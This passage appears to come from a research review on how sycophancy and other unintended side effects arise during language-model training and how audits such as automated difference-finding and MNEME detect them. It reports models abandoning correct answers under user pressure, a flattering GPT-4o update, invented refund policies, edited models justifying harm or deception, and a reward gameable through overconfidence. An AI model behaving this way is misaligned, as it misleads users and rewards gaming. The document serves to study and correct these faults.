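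Yang and colleagues also found a sycophancy direction in each final model and measured how strongly the training data activated it. Preference data did not consistently score higher per example than SFT data, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. In each family, the four highest-scoring datasets were all SFT datasets. However, preferred answers scored higher on average than rejected ones in all three families, so preference training wasn't neutral.

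Datasets about personas tended to score higher than other SFT data, so examples that teach a character might also teach the shop's assistant to agree with customers. But high-scoring examples tended to contain words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the scores may partly reflect a cheerful tone.

The results don't fully rule out preference training as a cause of sycophancy. Larger commercial models that had already been through preference training generated much of the SFT data, and their sycophancy may have carried over through those examples.

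### How firmly a model holds its answer

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that researchers disagree about the origin of sycophancy partly because they count changed answers. A model changes its answer only if the user's influence outweighs the model's initial confidence, so the count mixes the two. Yao and colleagues measured them separately:

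gap = log p(model's answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose one version of the shop's assistant gives the correct 14-day limit a probability of 60% and a 60-day limit 20%. The gap is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.1. A later version gives them 95% and 1%, for a gap of 4.6. If a customer's remark pushes both versions by 2, only the earlier one switches to 60 days, even though the remark influenced them equally.

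The study tested 13 checkpoints from five model families, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. Post-training increased the typical lead of a model's answer over the second-ranked answer to about two to twenty times its size in the base model. A released model can therefore change its answer less often than its base version without giving the user's claim any less weight.

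Yao and colleagues found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One is deferring to a claim that comes with the question, which every base model already did. The base models also gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of suggestions in each family on four datasets, and in 196 of 200 cases the same suggestion had the larger effect in the base and released models. Part of the effect didn't require a claim about which answer was correct. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B.

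The other kind is giving up an answer when the user objects to it. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Every later checkpoint abandoned its answers more often than its base model did at the same level of confidence. Even on the 20% of questions where they were most confident, the released models abandoned 6% to 52% of their correct answers.

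Naming an alternative answer had a stronger effect. Models trained beyond the base stage followed "I think the answer is X" on 12% to 52% of the questions they could answer correctly when it came with the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer. High confidence did little to prevent this in most families, and OLMo 2 gave up all of its most confident answers. The released version of Qwen2.5 was the exception, giving up only about a quarter of them.

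### Where to correct sycophancy

The two studies seem to disagree about base models. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3, did badly on SycEval, with a score of 59%. Yao and colleagues found that the same base model gave up at most about 20% of its answers after a bare objection, whatever its confidence, but about half when the user named an alternative. SycEval's objections escalate from simple disagreement to arguments and citations, which may explain much of the difference. SycEval also uses free-text answers and a judge model, while Yao and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters directly.

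The studies agree more about the later stages. In both studies, Tülu 3 gave in less often after preference training than after SFT, while OLMo models gave in more often. However, the studies used different generations of OLMo.

A developer who only adds a sycophancy penalty during preference training is therefore working against habits the model learned earlier from far more examples. Removing flattering examples from the SFT data would address the problem sooner. In the 2024 study of Llama-7B and Pythia, most of the loss in truthfulness likewise came from training the models to imitate preferred answers. But later training can also reduce a fault that began earlier. Preference training lowered SmolLM3's and Tülu 3's SycEval scores by more than 5 points each.

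The choice of signal matters as much as the stage. If the shop rewarded its assistant only for not changing its answer, the assistant could earn the reward by becoming more confident about everything, including a wrong refund limit. A better reward would depend on the customer's reason. The assistant should keep the 14-day limit when a customer merely objects, but reconsider it when the customer quotes a newer version of the policy.

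### Searching for changes that nobody specified

OpenAI missed the rise in flattery partly because it had no test for it. An audit can instead look for any systematic difference between two versions of a model. Such audits look for side effects after training, whereas AlignmentForecastBench tries to predict them beforehand.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, used language models to build such an audit. It sorts prompts into groups by subject and has both versions of the model answer them. One model reads about 20 pairs of answers from a group and proposes a difference, such as "the new version avoids giving concrete answers". A second model is then given new answers, without labels showing which version wrote them, and scores how well each fits the description.

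The audit accepts a proposed difference only if these scores separate the two versions better than chance. Because it tests many proposals at once, it applies a correction meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries among accepted differences at 5%. To check the method, Pope and colleagues secretly prompted a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas. The audit identified the persona in every run, although on average only 65% of the prompt groups revealed it.

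They then audited three modified models. The distilled model was Llama 3.1 8B, trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The knowledge-edited model was Llama 3 8B, with ten facts changed directly in its weights. The unlearning model was Llama 2 7B, after an attempt to make it forget Harry Potter. The table shows the average number of accepted differences over three runs, with the average AUROC in brackets (0.5 is equivalent to guessing).

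| Modification | Personality prompts (135 proposals) | BOLD, text completions (50 proposals) | TruthfulQA (15 proposals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 108 (0.740) | 25.3 (0.703) | 12.7 (0.707) |
| Knowledge editing | 41 (0.626) | 37.3 (0.709) | 12.7 (0.705) |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 (0.588) | 0.7 (0.578) |

Distillation was meant to teach the model reasoning, but it also changed how the model presented itself. The distilled model described itself as an AI without personal goals or feelings, while the original often adopted characters that wanted autonomy or power. The distilled model also rejected harm more consistently. The original appears to have been the version of Llama without chat training, so ordinary chat training might have had a similar effect.

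Knowledge editing, used to correct a few facts in the model's weights, also made it state false ones. The edited model often drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. One of the ten edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. The model also became more willing to justify harm or deception. Yes/no questions about personality had shown almost no change, so a developer who relied on them would have missed these effects.

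Unlearning had milder effects. The modified model left more blanks, gave vaguer answers and made more false statements when completing texts about people and other subjects, but its answers to the personality prompts did not detectably change.

The 5% limit applies to false discoveries, not to differences the audit misses. An accepted description can also be wrong in some details, since it only has to help a judge model tell the two versions apart. Pope and colleagues warn that the audit can miss rare failures because it compares typical answers.

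If invented policies rise from 5% to 9% of the shop's replies, even a judge that recognises every one of them reaches an AUROC of only 0.52, because most replies from the two versions still look alike. The weakest differences that the audit accepted had AUROCs of about 0.57, equivalent to a rise of 14 percentage points. To detect the smaller rise, the shop would need more test prompts or a direct count of invented policies. The audit is better suited to finding changes the shop hadn't thought to count, and it costs only about nine cents per proposal.

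### Comparing internal features

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents MNEME, a method that looks for side effects inside the model. MNEME runs the original and modified models on the same general text, about 200 million tokens. It then trains a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and describes both models' activations with one shared list of features. MNEME compares how strongly each feature contributes in the two models to find those that the modification strengthened or weakened. A language model then describes each feature in words. The method requires access to both models' activations, but not to the data used for the modification.

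MNEME was tested on three models from which hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity had been removed. Removing this knowledge can also damage harmless scientific knowledge. MNEME predicted which MMLU subjects the models would do worse on with 92% to 98% accuracy, compared with 47% for random guessing. Retraining the models on text that strongly activated the affected features partly reversed the damage.

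In a model trained on insecure code, MNEME scored 92.2% at predicting which academic subjects got worse and 68.2% at detecting harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can weaken refusal, and in a model trained this way MNEME scored 92.9% at detecting harmful features. GPT-4o did slightly better, at 94.1%, by guessing from a description of the training. These figures come from the paper's detailed results, but its introduction gives 50% for insecure code and 85% for ordinary instructions.

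The scores for harmful behaviour also don't measure how often MNEME reports side effects that don't exist. Its accuracy in these tests appears to equal the share of real side effects it caught, which happens when a test contains only real side effects. A method that always predicted harm would score 100% on such a test.

### An average that hid the harm

A side effect can also disappear when developers average over all users. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked models to answer a survey question as members of 63 demographic groups in China, Slovakia and the United States. The question was "How important is God in your life?", on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared 100 answers per group with real answers from the World Values Survey, using the distance

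W = (1/9) · Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|

where F(k) is the share of answers at or below k, and the sum runs from k = 1 to 9. Identical distributions have a distance of 0. If everyone in a group answered 10 and the model always answered 5, the distance would be 5/9, or 0.56.

They then fine-tuned Bielik-11B, a Polish model, to improve its answers for the five groups it represented worst, all of them American. The training data came from 236 other survey questions and left out religion. The distance for these five groups fell by an average of 16.8%. Over the other 58 groups it rose by 0.019, which was not statistically significant. The countries, however, had very different results:

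| Groups outside the training data | Number | Average change in distance | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23 | +0.077 | 20 |
| Slovakia | 23 | −0.032 | 3 |
| United States | 12 | +0.008 | 6 |

For the Chinese groups, the average increase was 50.2%. After training, the five worst-represented groups were all Chinese, and four of them consisted of people aged 65 or over. None of the original five remained. The largest distance among the five rose from 0.365 to 0.439, so at least one group was now represented worse than any of the original five had been.

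Czolgowski and Iyasele explain that the adapter pushed answers upwards for everyone. This helped with religious Americans and Slovaks but not with mostly secular Chinese respondents. The same method failed on the Chinese model Qwen3-4B, where training on five Chinese groups worsened results for four of them and improved results for most of the American groups.

The significance test was also a weak check for side effects. Czolgowski and Iyasele corrected for running four tests, which reduces false alarms but makes real harm harder to detect. Without the correction, the p-value for Bielik's side effects would be about 0.08 instead of 0.325. The 95% interval for the average change runs from roughly zero to +0.04, so the average harm could be more than half as large as the 0.058 improvement in the target groups.

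The results come from a single survey question, so the pattern may differ on other subjects, but the same statistical problem applies to the shop. Suppose half of 1,000 conversations concern deliveries and half concern refunds. If role training cuts the rate of invented facts from 8% to 2% for deliveries but raises it from 2% to 8% for refunds, the overall rate stays at 5%. The shop would see no side effect, even though the legally risky errors about refunds had quadrupled.

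### Teaching values instead of correcting faults one by one

These checks leave developers with a growing list of faults to measure and perhaps train against. OpenAI now also emphasises a different approach, and in October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

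This approach could handle several faults together. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of. An assistant that had really learned this principle would not invent a refund limit or claim to have been made by another company. Faithfulness to human intent would cover keeping to its assigned role, because developers direct how their applications behave within OpenAI's limits. A model that understood the reasons for these principles might also avoid faults that nobody had listed.

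The approach is still unproven. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not fully reflect the new version. It also compares the approach to that of Anthropic, which guides its models with a written "constitution". A written principle alone is not enough. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, and OpenAI's rewards took the Model Spec into account, yet the GPT-4o update still flattered users.

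The examples used to explain the principles matter too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in hard cases. For the shop, an easy example would be a sympathetic reply to a bereaved customer who qualifies for a refund, since telling the customer so is both caring and honest. A harder, more useful example would be a customer who has just missed the deadline, because the assistant might invent an exception out of sympathy.

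Teaching a model values can also have side effects. If a model learned "care" mainly as a warm manner, it might make more factual errors, as the warm models in the Oxford study did.
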